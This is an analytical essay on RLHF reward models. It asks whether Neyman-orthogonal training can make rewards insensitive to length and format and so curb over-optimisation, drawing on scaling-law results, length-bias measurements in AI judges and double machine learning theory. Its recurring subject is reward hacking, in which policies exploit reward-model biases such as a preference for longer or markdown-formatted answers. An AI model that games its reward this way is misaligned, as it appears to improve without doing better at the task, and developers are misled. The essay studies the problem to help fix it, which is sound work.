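# Neyman orthogonality in reward models: can first-order insensitivity to length and format prevent over-optimisation?

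## Reward models, length bias and over-optimisation

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. It is usually a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. Developers train it on comparisons in which people or other AI systems choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then train a second language model, the policy, to produce responses that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT in 2022, and it became a standard stage in the training of chat assistants.

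A reward model's score is a substitute for the true reward, the quality that developers want the score to measure. Nobody observes the true reward directly, so experiments approximate it with a stronger judge, human raters or factual accuracy. The score can diverge from the true reward because of a nuisance feature, a measurable property of a response, such as its length or use of markdown, that should not by itself raise the score. If raters tend to choose longer answers, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy learns to write them. Raising a score without doing better at the underlying task is called reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the exploitation of writing style, especially length, its most common form.

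Neyman orthogonality is a condition from semiparametric statistics under which small errors in estimating a secondary quantity have no first-order effect on the estimate of interest. If the secondary quantity is the effect of length on people's choices, it seems that small errors in estimating that effect would barely change the learned reward. It is an open question whether such a reward would stay accurate once a policy trains against it.

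### Fitting a reward and optimising against it

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the chance of a rater choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Training fits the reward function r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising the average of log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over pairs of a chosen response y_w and a rejected one y_l. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities. Comparisons can therefore identify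 only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

In the linear case, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response. Fitting it is a logistic regression of the raters' choices on the differences between the two responses' features. If length is one of those features, it gets whatever weight best predicts the choices. The regression doesn't distinguish a preference for long answers from a preference for the content that long answers tend to contain.

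The simplest way to use the finished model is best-of-n selection: draw n responses from the policy, score them all and keep the highest. The policy itself does not change. Reinforcement learning does change it, and here developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The policy π maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two coincide, and its unit with natural logarithms is the nat. The weight β sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

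π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

If Z(x) is the constant that makes the right-hand side sum to one, then for each prompt the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from this distribution, so it is largest when π equals that distribution. Training algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) are designed to find this solution but only approximate it.

Because of the exponential, the effect of a fixed reward error grows quickly with the optimisation strength, t = 1/β. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.5 higher. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy produces the longer response 2.7 times as often as the shorter one. At β = 0.1, it does so about 148 times as often.

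### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the reward model's score while true reward stalls or falls. The classic measurement is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Using human judgments to track true reward throughout optimisation was too expensive, so the researchers replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against these trained models and tracked the labelling model's score as the true reward.

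With d for the square root of the divergence from the initial policy, and a and b for constants fitted to each set-up, true reward followed

- R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n selection,
- R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the gain has fallen to zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it still fit when they tested it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true reward. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence. Surprisingly, the KL penalty did not increase true reward at a given divergence and had the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

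Random error alone would not easily produce the fall in true reward. Gao and colleagues show that if the learned score were true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, true reward would keep rising with the score, but more slowly. A decline suggests either noise that is not normally distributed or errors that optimisation can exploit. Liu and colleagues describe the second possibility as a distribution shift, in which the reward model is trained on one population of responses but the optimised policy produces another. Accuracy on the first population then does not guarantee accuracy on the second.

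The same curve has since appeared in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods. Adding a length correction to the objective changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but it did not cure over-optimisation and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) added the missing variable, the amount of preference data. Using a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true reward and up to 300,000 comparisons, they found that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. By this rule, doubling the data supports only about 0.7 nats of further optimisation.

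### How much of the gain was length

These curves don't show which errors the policy exploits. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for one such error, a bias toward length, in three preference datasets: WebGPT (human judgments of long answers to questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (machine-generated comparisons of dialogue). They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, grouped the responses from before and after training into length bands 20 tokens wide, and measured how much reward rose within each band. Any remaining gain came from responses getting longer.

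| Data | Mean tokens, before → after PPO | Share of reward gain within length bands | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

A shift towards longer answers accounts for about 98% of the increase in reward on WebGPT. The Stack figure is less informative because the untrained model's answers were already close to the length limit and could not get much longer.

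The last two columns come from a test in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model about as often as ordinary PPO did. The raters were language models simulating human judgement and may be biased towards longer answers, so the win rates are weak evidence that longer answers were better. But such a bias does not fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, although those answers averaged 141 tokens against 118 for the policy trained only on length. Training for length had therefore changed something besides length, perhaps because the KL penalty steered the policy away from repetition and towards fuller description.

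### Length bias in 2026

Those were small models from 2023, but the pressure towards length has persisted. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study of reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from a checklist of criteria. In that study, criteria that require something to be present made up 90.2% of the weight, and satisfying them was associated with longer responses.

The best evidence on the current size of length bias concerns AI judges, which are language models that compare two answers. They are similar to reward models and often supply the comparisons used to train them. Many experiments also use AI judges in place of the true reward, so a judge's bias toward length can affect both the training data and the evaluation in the same experiment.

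Measurements of length bias in judges conflict, sometimes for the same model. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of paired answers, and correlated the difference in length with the verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, and 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. Each judge's score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40 and Llama 3.3-70B +0.44, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12.

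The gap between the two Gemini figures is too wide to be explained by their different scales alone. A raw correlation does not hold quality fixed, so if the shorter answer in a benchmark is often the better one, a judge's preferences for length and for quality can offset each other and leave a correlation near zero. Norman and colleagues also used a single set of instructions and switched off the judges' built-in reasoning, and they caution against generalising. Soumik's pairs isolate length better, though there are only 50 of them.

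A judge's response to length also depends on what the extra words contain. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found that GPT-4o-mini always chose the more elaborate of two answers with equal content, but marked down answers padded with obvious filler. Across the fifteen judges they tested, the preference for elaboration was strong in cheap models and close to zero in most of the leading ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite preference. (Their coefficients are better suited to ranking the judges than to measuring the absolute size of the bias, and some leading models were tested on only one or two test sets.) The newest judges have moved further away from favouring length. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padded the better of two answers and tested five current models on the pairs, including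 GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. All five turned against the padded answer often enough to count as biased, even though the prompt told them to ignore length, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured padding.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of news summaries and found that the longer one won 74% of the pairs that four LLM judges decided. The figure was 57% when all summaries had the same length budget. Without human verdicts on the same pairs, we cannot tell how much of the 74% was bias and how much was useful extra content.

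The size and even the sign of length bias now vary with the judge and with the kind of text that makes an answer longer, so there is no single bias to correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds a similar split among current reward models on maths answers, with some models now penalising verbosity. A negative bias is no safer under optimisation, because it rewards the policy for leaving things out. Formatting may be the bigger problem. Four of Soumik's five judges preferred markdown to plain prose with the same content, by margins of +0.40 to +0.76, while two human annotators chose markdown only 57% of the time.

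### The argument

The argument that a length-insensitive reward would prevent over-optimisation has four premises. Neyman orthogonality is relevant to the second, as one possible way to train the reward model. The third concerns the policy distribution, which is the distribution of prompts and responses under the optimised policy. This can differ from any data available when the reward model was fitted.

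1. Length earns reward that the true objective does not pay.
2. Training can remove that dependence on the available data.
3. The removal holds on the responses that the optimised policy writes.
4. Nothing else in the reward is comparably exploitable.

Therefore optimisation no longer lowers true reward.

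## What Neyman orthogonality is and what it guarantees

The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the orthogonality condition in 1959 for hypothesis tests. It became widely used in machine learning after Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues combined it with data splitting in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2018). This combination, which they called double machine learning, allows a random forest or neural network to estimate the secondary quantity (here, the effect of length).

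### Target, nuisance function and score

The target θ₀ is the quantity of interest. The nuisance function η₀ is an unknown function that the analyst has to estimate on the way to it. A score ψ(W; θ, η) links the two: it is a formula in the data W, a candidate target and a candidate nuisance function, and it averages zero at the true values,

E[ψ(W; θ₀, η₀)] = 0.

The analyst estimates η₀, inserts the estimate into the score and solves for the θ that makes the sample average zero. Several scores can identify the same target, and they differ in how strongly an error in the nuisance estimate moves the answer. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, call a score Neyman orthogonal if it also satisfies

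d/ds E[ψ(W; θ₀, η₀ + s(η − η₀))] = 0 at s = 0, for every candidate η.

Neyman orthogonality means that moving a small step of size s away from the true nuisance function, in any direction, can change the average score in proportion to s² but not s. A step of 0.1 then has an effect of order 0.01.

Machine learning usually minimises a loss instead of solving an equation. For an average loss L(θ, η), Foster and Syrgkanis (2019), in *Orthogonal Statistical Learning*, state the condition as a mixed derivative:

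∂²/∂u∂s L(θ₀ + u(θ − θ₀), η₀ + s(η − η₀)) = 0 at u = s = 0, for every candidate θ and η.

The derivative in u gives the direction in which training pushes the target. The condition requires that a small error in the nuisance function leave this derivative unchanged to first order at the optimum, though the error may still raise or lower the loss itself. The two versions are closely related because the gradient of the loss with respect to the target is a score. Yu, Mehta and colleagues (2025) show in *Stochastic Gradients under Nuisances* that a loss is orthogonal whenever its gradient is.

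Most scores are not orthogonal, but Neyman showed how to convert them when the model specifies a likelihood. Bonhomme, Jochmans and Weidner (2026), in *Orthogonal Moments in Likelihood Models*, describe his method as a projection. It subtracts the part of the original score that the nuisance parameters' scores can explain, and the remainder is orthogonal.

### The partially linear model

The standard example has two equations:

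Y = θD + g(X) + ε, where E[ε | D, X] = 0,

D = m(X) + V, where E[V | X] = 0.

Let Y be a rater's mark for a response, X the length of the response and D a separate measure of its quality, such as the share of its claims that are correct. The target θ is the weight that raters give to quality. The function g(X) is the effect of length on the mark at a given quality, and m(X) is the average quality of responses of that length. V is the part of quality that length does not predict. (Numerical marks keep the algebra simple; comparisons between responses need a different loss.)

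One approach is to estimate g, subtract the estimate ĝ from the marks and regress what is left on D. This is the plug-in estimate, and its score is (Y − g(X) − θD)·D. If ĝ = g + sΔg, the average score at the true θ is

−s·E[Δg(X)·D] = −s·E[Δg(X)·m(X)].

This is proportional to s, so the score is not orthogonal. When longer responses are also better on average, an error in the estimated effect of length is correlated with quality and so biases the estimated effect of quality. Ahrens and colleagues compare this to omitted-variable bias.

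The orthogonal approach removes length from both sides. Let ℓ(X) = E[Y | X], the average mark at each length, which equals θm(X) + g(X). The score is

[(Y − ℓ(X)) − θ(D − m(X))] · (D − m(X)).

Suppose the estimates are ℓ + sΔℓ and m + sΔm. At the true θ, the first factor becomes ε − s(Δℓ − θΔm) and the second becomes V − sΔm. Multiplying them gives four terms. The products εV and εΔm average zero because ε has mean zero given D and X. The product of V with (Δℓ − θΔm) averages zero because V has mean zero given X. What remains is

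s²·E[(Δℓ − θΔm)·Δm].

There is no term in s, so the score is orthogonal. Setting its sample average to zero and solving for θ gives the residual-on-residual estimator

θ̂ = Σ D̃ᵢỸᵢ / Σ D̃ᵢ², with D̃ᵢ = Dᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ) and Ỹᵢ = Yᵢ − ℓ̂(Xᵢ).

We compute it by predicting both quality and the mark from length, then regressing the prediction errors for the mark on those for quality. Both predictions are ordinary regressions, so this is easier in practice than the plug-in method, which needs g, a function that is hard to isolate without already knowing θ.

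### Cross-fitting and the product of errors

The derivation treated the nuisance errors as fixed functions of X. If the same responses train m̂ and ℓ̂ and then enter the estimate of θ, the nuisance errors depend on the noise in those responses, and the terms that averaged zero need not do so. Cross-fitting restores the independence in three steps:

1. Split the data at random into K parts.
2. For each part, fit m̂ and ℓ̂ on the other K − 1 parts, and compute residuals for the part left out.
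3. Pool the residuals from all the parts and estimate θ once.

Every response contributes to both stages, but no response helps to fit the nuisance functions that produce its own residuals.

Chernozhukov and colleagues show why a good nuisance estimate is not enough without cross-fitting. They construct an estimate ĝ that equals the true g plus a small fraction of each observation's own noise. The fraction shrinks almost as fast as 1/√N, where N is the sample size, so ĝ is excellent by the usual measures. Yet estimating θ from the same data makes the bias grow without limit relative to the sampling noise. Fitting ĝ on separate data eliminates this bias. Ahrens and colleagues found a similar failure in a simulation with 1,000 observations, a true θ of zero and 200 instruments (variables that affect the outcome only through D). With an orthogonal score and boosted trees but no cross-fitting,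 the average estimate was 0.37, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. With cross-fitting, the average was −0.02, and 96% of the intervals contained the true value.

Once the nuisance errors are independent of the data used for θ, the large-sample error of the residual-on-residual estimator is

θ̂ − θ ≈ (E[Δm·Δℓ] − θ·E[Δm²]) / (Var V + E[Δm²]).

Each term in the numerator is a product of two nuisance errors. If both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the rate of ordinary sampling noise. With 10,000 responses, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01. The nuisance estimates can therefore be about ten times less accurate than the target estimate, and the analyst can still compute standard errors as if the nuisance functions were known.

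A smooth function of length alone is easy to estimate this well, but the task is much harder if the effect of length also depends on the prompt, the topic and the formatting. Ahrens and colleagues note that no known method reaches the n^(−1/4) rate for a high-dimensional function with no simplifying structure, and that many guarantees do not cover machine-learning methods with default settings. When they re-analysed a study of an online labour market in which X included the text of job postings, estimates of θ varied enough between reasonable learning methods to change the economic conclusion.

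### A worked example

Let θ = 1, m(X) = h(X) with E[h²] = 1, and Var V = 1, so that half of the variation in quality comes from length. Assume unlimited data, so that nuisance error is the only source of error in θ̂.

If the plug-in method uses ĝ = g + 0.1h, the error in θ̂ is −E[0.1h·h]/E[D²] = −0.1/2 = −0.05. If the orthogonal method uses m̂ = m + 0.1h and ℓ̂ = ℓ − 0.1h, the residuals are V − 0.1h for quality and V + ε + 0.1h for the mark. Then θ̂ = (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.98, an error of about −0.02. The table repeats the calculation for smaller nuisance errors, and for Var V = 0.1, where length predicts 91% of the variation in quality.

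| Var V | Size of nuisance errors | Plug-in error in θ | Orthogonal error in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1h | −0.050 | −0.020 |
| 1 | 0.05h | −0.025 | −0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.1h | −0.091 | −0.182 |
| 0.1 | 0.05h | −0.045 | −0.049 |
| 0.1 | 0.025h | −0.023 | −0.012 |

With Var V = 1, halving the nuisance errors halves the plug-in error and quarters the orthogonal one. With Var V = 0.1 and nuisance errors of 0.1h, the orthogonal estimate is twice as far off as the plug-in. It still improves faster as the nuisance errors shrink, and becomes the better estimate once they fall below about 0.046h, compared with 0.27h when Var V = 1. Orthogonality thus guarantees that the error shrinks faster as the nuisance estimates improve, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller error at a given level of nuisance accuracy.

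The example is somewhat unfair to both methods. It gives the orthogonal estimate nuisance errors of opposite signs. If both regressions had erred by +0.1h, the errors would have cancelled and θ̂ would have been exactly 1. It also puts the plug-in estimate's error entirely along h, the part of quality that length predicts. But it favours the plug-in method by letting it estimate g equally well in both cases. When length nearly determines quality, the data can hardly separate the effects of length and quality, so an error in g as small as 0.1h would be hard to achieve.

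### When length nearly determines quality

The orthogonal estimate gets worse because its error formula divides by the variation in quality that remains after removing length. In *Finite-Sample Failures and Condition-Number Diagnostics in Double Machine Learning*, Saco (2025) defines a condition number as one over this remaining variation, measured by the mean squared residual of D, and shows that it multiplies both the random error and the bias from the nuisance functions. In the worked example, the condition number at the true m rises from 1 to 10 as Var V falls from 1 to 0.1.

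Saco simulated a partially linear model with a true θ of 1 and ten control variables, and varied the share of D that the controls predict. The results below are for 2,000 observations. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true θ.

| Share of D predicted by X | Linear regression: coverage | Linear regression: interval width | Random forest: coverage | Random forest: average error |
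|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 95% | 0.10 | 82% | −0.03 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.17 | 60% | −0.06 |
| 97% | 95% | 0.32 | 40% | −0.10 |

The intervals remained reliable with linear nuisance models but became three times as wide. With random forests they became badly misleading, and more data made this worse. At a share of 97%, coverage was 96% with 500 observations but fell with the larger sample, which narrowed the intervals without reducing the bias.

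The diagnostic did not clearly flag the worst case. When X could predict 97% of D, the condition number was 7.9 for linear regression but only 2.0 for the random forest. The forest predicted D less well and left some of the controls' influence in the residuals, which overstated the remaining variation. The condition number also depends on the units of D, so a cut-off from one dataset does not carry over to another. The share of D that X predicts is easier to compare across datasets.

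The small "second-order" error is a result about growing samples with the amount of usable variation held fixed. *Calibrated Inference for the Conditional Average Treatment Effect in the Few-Placebo Regime* (2026) shows that with very few untreated cases, the usual orthogonal estimator of treatment effects stays unbiased but its variance becomes very large, and weighting the data to reduce the variance brings the bias back. For models with instruments, *Weak-Instrument Inference and Model Diagnostics in Double Machine Learning* (2026) shows that a small standard error does not establish precision when little usable variation remains.

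This matters for preference data because better answers are often longer. If nearly every good answer in a dataset is long and nearly every poor one is short, removing length also removes most of the information about quality. Collecting pairs with similar length but different quality would help more than a better loss because it directly increases Var V.

### Higher-order orthogonality

Removing the second-order term as well as the first might help further. *Orthogonal Machine Learning* (Mackey, Syrgkanis and Zadik, 2017) defines a score as k-th order orthogonal if all its average derivatives in the nuisance functions, up to order k, are zero at the truth. Nuisance errors then only need to shrink faster than n^(−1/(2k+2)), which is the familiar n^(−1/4) for k = 1 and n^(−1/6) for k = 2. With 10,000 observations, going from first to second order raises the tolerable nuisance error from about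 0.1 to about 0.2.

In the partially linear model, whether such a score exists depends on the distribution of V. Mackey and colleagues prove that if V is normally distributed given X, every second-order orthogonal score has an average slope of zero in θ. Values of θ on either side of the truth then satisfy the equation equally well to first order, so solving it cannot estimate θ at the usual rate. If V is not normal, they construct a usable score by replacing the final factor D − m(X) with a suitably corrected higher power of it. The squared version requires V to be skewed, and the cubed version requires V to have heavier or lighter tails than a normal distribution.

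They tested the cubed version on simulated sales data with 5,000 observations and 1,000 control variables, 100 of which mattered. The true θ was 3, and V took only four values, to imitate occasional discounts from a standard price. The ordinary orthogonal estimate averaged 2.78 with a standard deviation of 0.022, so its bias was ten times its standard deviation. The second-order estimate averaged 3.00 with a standard deviation of 0.032.

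Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis (2025), in *It's Hard to Be Normal*, later showed that the obstacle is not specific to this construction. When V is normal, no estimator that knows the nuisance functions only through black-box estimates can improve on the worst-case rate of double machine learning, apart from logarithmic factors. Their lower bound is proportional to the product of the two nuisance errors divided by Var V, so these estimators cannot avoid the ill-conditioning either. They prove a similar limit when D takes only two values, such as whether an answer is correct. When V is not normal and is independent of X, they can achieve any order of robustness for which the distribution of V has the required non-zero cumulant (a summary of its shape, like skewness). A quality score that adds up many small influences may be close to normal, which would leave little room to improve on double machine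 learning.

Making a score more robust also generally leaves it with less information about the target. Bonhomme and colleagues compare Neyman orthogonality and its higher-order versions with full orthogonality, under which the average score is zero at every value of the nuisance parameters, not just near the true values. Each stronger condition reduces sensitivity to the nuisance parameters by projecting out more of the original score, and full orthogonality may leave no information about the target.

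### From one weight to a whole reward function

A reward model is a function with very many parameters, so a result about a single weight θ does not cover it. Foster and Syrgkanis's theory allows the target to be a function, including a neural network. Their procedure fits the nuisance function on one half of the data, inserts it into the loss, and fits the target on the other half. They measure the result by excess risk, which is the fitted target's loss minus the lowest achievable loss, both computed at the true nuisance function.

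If the loss is orthogonal, smooth and strongly curved in the target's predictions, then with high probability

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (4/λ)·R_target + C·(R_nuisance)⁴.

Here θ* is the best available target function, λ measures the curvature of the loss, R_nuisance bounds the error of the estimated nuisance function, and R_target bounds the excess risk of the second stage with that estimate held fixed. The constant C grows as λ shrinks. Excess risk has a bound of the same form. The fourth power matches the earlier results because the left-hand side is a squared distance, so the distance itself depends on the square of the nuisance error. Without strong curvature, the excess risk depends on the square, rather than the fourth power, of the nuisance error, and the loss must be orthogonal at every candidate target, not only at θ*.

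The result assumes that the second stage finds a target with nearly the lowest loss, but not that the network can represent the true function or that the best fit is unique. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) presents the bound as the sum of two errors, one from fitting the target under the estimated loss and one from the nuisance estimate. Orthogonality reduces only the nuisance error, so the error from learning the reward from limited comparisons stays as large as before. The guide also shows that fast rates are possible without splitting the data, but only under further restrictions on the complexity of the functions.

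Developers train reward models by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters after each small batch of data. Yu and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a neighbourhood of the best parameters. The neighbourhood's squared radius scales with the fourth power of the nuisance error for an orthogonal loss, and with the square of that error for a non-orthogonal one. Their proof requires the loss to be strongly convex in the parameters, meaning that it is bowl-shaped with a single minimum. Linear reward models with suitable regularisation can meet this requirement, but deep networks generally do not.

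### The limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers errors in estimating a target that someone has already chosen. Ahrens and colleagues stress that double machine learning is useful only once the target is well defined and the assumptions connecting it to the data are clear. Suppose raters also favour a confident tone, and confident answers tend to score higher on the quality measure at every length. Then ε is correlated with V, and the estimate converges to θ + E[εV]/Var V, however accurately the analyst estimates the effect of length.

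The guarantee is also local. In the worked example with Var V = 1, nuisance errors of 0.5h give the orthogonal estimate an error of −0.40 and the plug-in estimate an error of −0.25. The orthogonal estimate does worse even though its derivative at the truth is still zero, because the nuisance estimates are too far from the truth.

Lastly, the averages in the theory are taken over the distribution that produced the data, so a nuisance estimate can be accurate on average but badly wrong for rare responses. Suppose one training response in 10,000 is extremely long, and the estimated effect of length is wrong by 5 points for those responses and exact for all others. The root-mean-square error is only 0.05 points. If developers subtract the estimated effect from the reward and the optimised policy then writes mostly extremely long responses, the typical error becomes 5 points.

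## Five meanings of "insensitive to length"

A reward model that is "insensitive to length" may have any of five properties. One concerns the training loss, three concern the pattern of scores in a dataset, and one concerns what happens when someone edits a response. Below, r is the learned reward and L is length, measured in standard deviations from the average. ℒ is the training loss, with target r and nuisance function η, and y(a) is the response y with its length changed to a and everything else kept the same.

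- Neyman orthogonality: ∂²/∂u∂s ℒ(r₀ + uΔr, η₀ + sΔη) = 0 at u = s = 0, for all directions Δr and Δη.
- Zero correlation: Cov(r, L) = 0.
- Constant conditional mean: E[r | L] = E[r] at every length.
- Independence: P(r ≤ c | L) = P(r ≤ c) for every score c and every length.
- Counterfactual invariance: r(x, y(a)) = r(x, y(b)) for all lengths a and b.

Neyman orthogonality is a property of a loss, while the other four are properties of a finished reward, whatever loss produced it. Zero correlation, a constant conditional mean and independence also depend on the distribution of responses, so a reward can have them on the audit distribution (the prompts and responses developers test it on) and lack them elsewhere.

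### Correlation, conditional mean and independence

Independence implies that the conditional mean E[r | L] is a constant c. This in turn implies zero correlation (assuming finite variances), because Cov(r, L) = E[(L − E[L])·c] = 0. Neither converse holds.

A reward can be uncorrelated with length even when length completely determines it. One example is r = L² − 1, where length L has a standard normal distribution under the reference policy. The covariance of r and L is E[L³ − L], which is zero because L³ and L both have mean zero. Yet a response of average length scores −1, and one that is three standard deviations longer or shorter scores 8.

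The difference shows up under optimisation. At optimisation strength t = 1/β, the optimal policy's density over length is proportional to the original normal density, exp(−L²/2), times exp(t(L² − 1)). This simplifies to a normal density with mean zero and variance 1/(1 − 2t). The variance of length rises from 1 at t = 0 to 2 at t = 0.25, 5 at t = 0.4 and 10 at t = 0.45. It grows without bound as t approaches 0.5, where the optimal policy no longer exists. Real responses have a minimum and a maximum length, so strong optimisation would instead push them towards those two extremes.

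Average length never changes in this example, so a developer who tracks only the average would notice nothing. *Reward Bias Substitution* classifies corrections by how they change the averages of features, and acknowledges that this approach misses such cases. It argues that this matters little in practice because the known biases towards length, confidence and flattery mostly shift the average.

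Zero correlation also depends on the average length of the audit responses. If they are on average m standard deviations longer than the reference policy's, the covariance between L² − 1 and L becomes 2m. In a similar simulation, *Reward Bias Substitution* used a reward with a weight of 1 on both length and its square. When the average length in the audit distribution moved from 0 to −1.5, the estimated linear weight on length went from 1.0 to −1.4. A developer who subtracted the estimated length term would have added a length bonus to a reward that already favoured longer responses at the reference policy's average length.

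*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) penalises mutual information instead of correlation, because the Pearson coefficient captures only linear relationships. Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent. Independence is also a stronger requirement than a constant conditional mean. A reward can have the same average at every length but vary more among long responses, so that most of the very highest scores go to long ones.

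All three properties can mislead if developers pool different prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 300 words that score 0 and 2, and another has answers of 300 and 500 words that score −2 and 0. The average score is 0 at every length, but for each prompt the longer answer scores 2 points higher. A policy chooses among responses to the same prompt, so it can exploit this difference. The useful version of each property therefore conditions on the prompt, for example E[r | L, x] = E[r | x]. *Reward Bias Substitution* does something similar for linear measures by subtracting each prompt's average from both the score and the feature.

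### Changing only the length

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) introduced counterfactual invariance to describe classifiers whose predictions stay the same under irrelevant edits to a text. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied it to reward models, with length as one of the irrelevant features.

Invariance and independence can conflict. Suppose the quality of a response is D = L + V, where L is its standardised length and V is the part of quality that length does not predict. L and V are independent standard normal variables. Consider an edit that adds one standard deviation of length and leaves quality unchanged.

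| Reward | Correlation with length | Effect of the edit on the score |
|---|---|---|
| r = D | 0.71 | 0 |
| r = D − L = V | 0 | −1 |

The reward D is counterfactually invariant but correlated with length, because better answers tend to be longer. The reward V is fully independent of length but penalises the edit. Neither property implies the other, and in this example no reward built from D and L has both properties unless it is constant.

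Veitch and colleagues prove that invariance does imply independence when the text causes the label and nobody has selected the examples by feature and label together. Their causal diagram allows a hidden common cause of the feature and the label, but not a hidden common cause of the feature and the content that the feature doesn't affect. Preference data may well violate this second assumption, since a stronger model can write answers that are both longer and more accurate.

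The implication changes with other causal structures. If the label causes the text, an invariant prediction is independent of the feature only among examples with the same label. The same holds if selection creates a purely spurious association, for example if developers discarded long answers that lost their comparison. Veitch and colleagues warn that independence across all examples and independence within each label are generally incompatible, and that enforcing the wrong one may discard useful information without producing invariance. Wang and colleagues tested both, one across all responses and the other separately among chosen and rejected responses.

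*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a more general rule. If a prediction is invariant to a feature, the two are independent after conditioning on a valid adjustment set, which is a set of variables that accounts for every non-causal link between them. For a reward model, that set would probably have to include the prompt and the identity of the model that wrote the response.

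Fawkes and Evans use two binary variables to show that independence implies very little about invariance. For length, suppose that half of the short responses and half of the long ones receive a good verdict, so the verdict is independent of length. It could be that length never affects the verdict, or that changing the length always reverses it, with half of the responses doing better when long and the other half when short. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, as does any mixture of them. More generally, Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions puts any lower bound on the probability that a prediction stays the same when the feature changes.

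This result concerns data in which nobody observes the edited version. A reward model is easier to test because anyone who can write the edited response can also score it. *RATE* (2024) measures a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute such as length by the average treatment effect, the average change in score when only that attribute changes. It also considers the effect separately for responses with and without the attribute, since adding length and removing it may not have equal and opposite effects. An average effect of zero is weaker than invariance because gains on some responses can cancel losses on others.

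Wang and colleagues point out that it is difficult to turn a response of length 100 into its counterpart of length 50. Because AI judges can treat padding and elaboration differently, "the same response but longer" has no meaning until the designer specifies how to lengthen it. Defining that edit very broadly would leave little to reward. Fawkes and Evans prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that the feature does not influence. If length influenced every aspect of a response, the only invariant reward would be a constant for each prompt.

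### Why Neyman orthogonality is separate

Making a loss orthogonal does not change the quantity it is meant to estimate. *Overlap-Adaptive Regularization for Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary and orthogonal losses for estimating how a treatment's effect varies between people. The two have the same minimiser unless the nuisance functions contain errors. By the same logic, if a reward model's original target rewards length, an orthogonal loss for that target will recover the reward for length more reliably.

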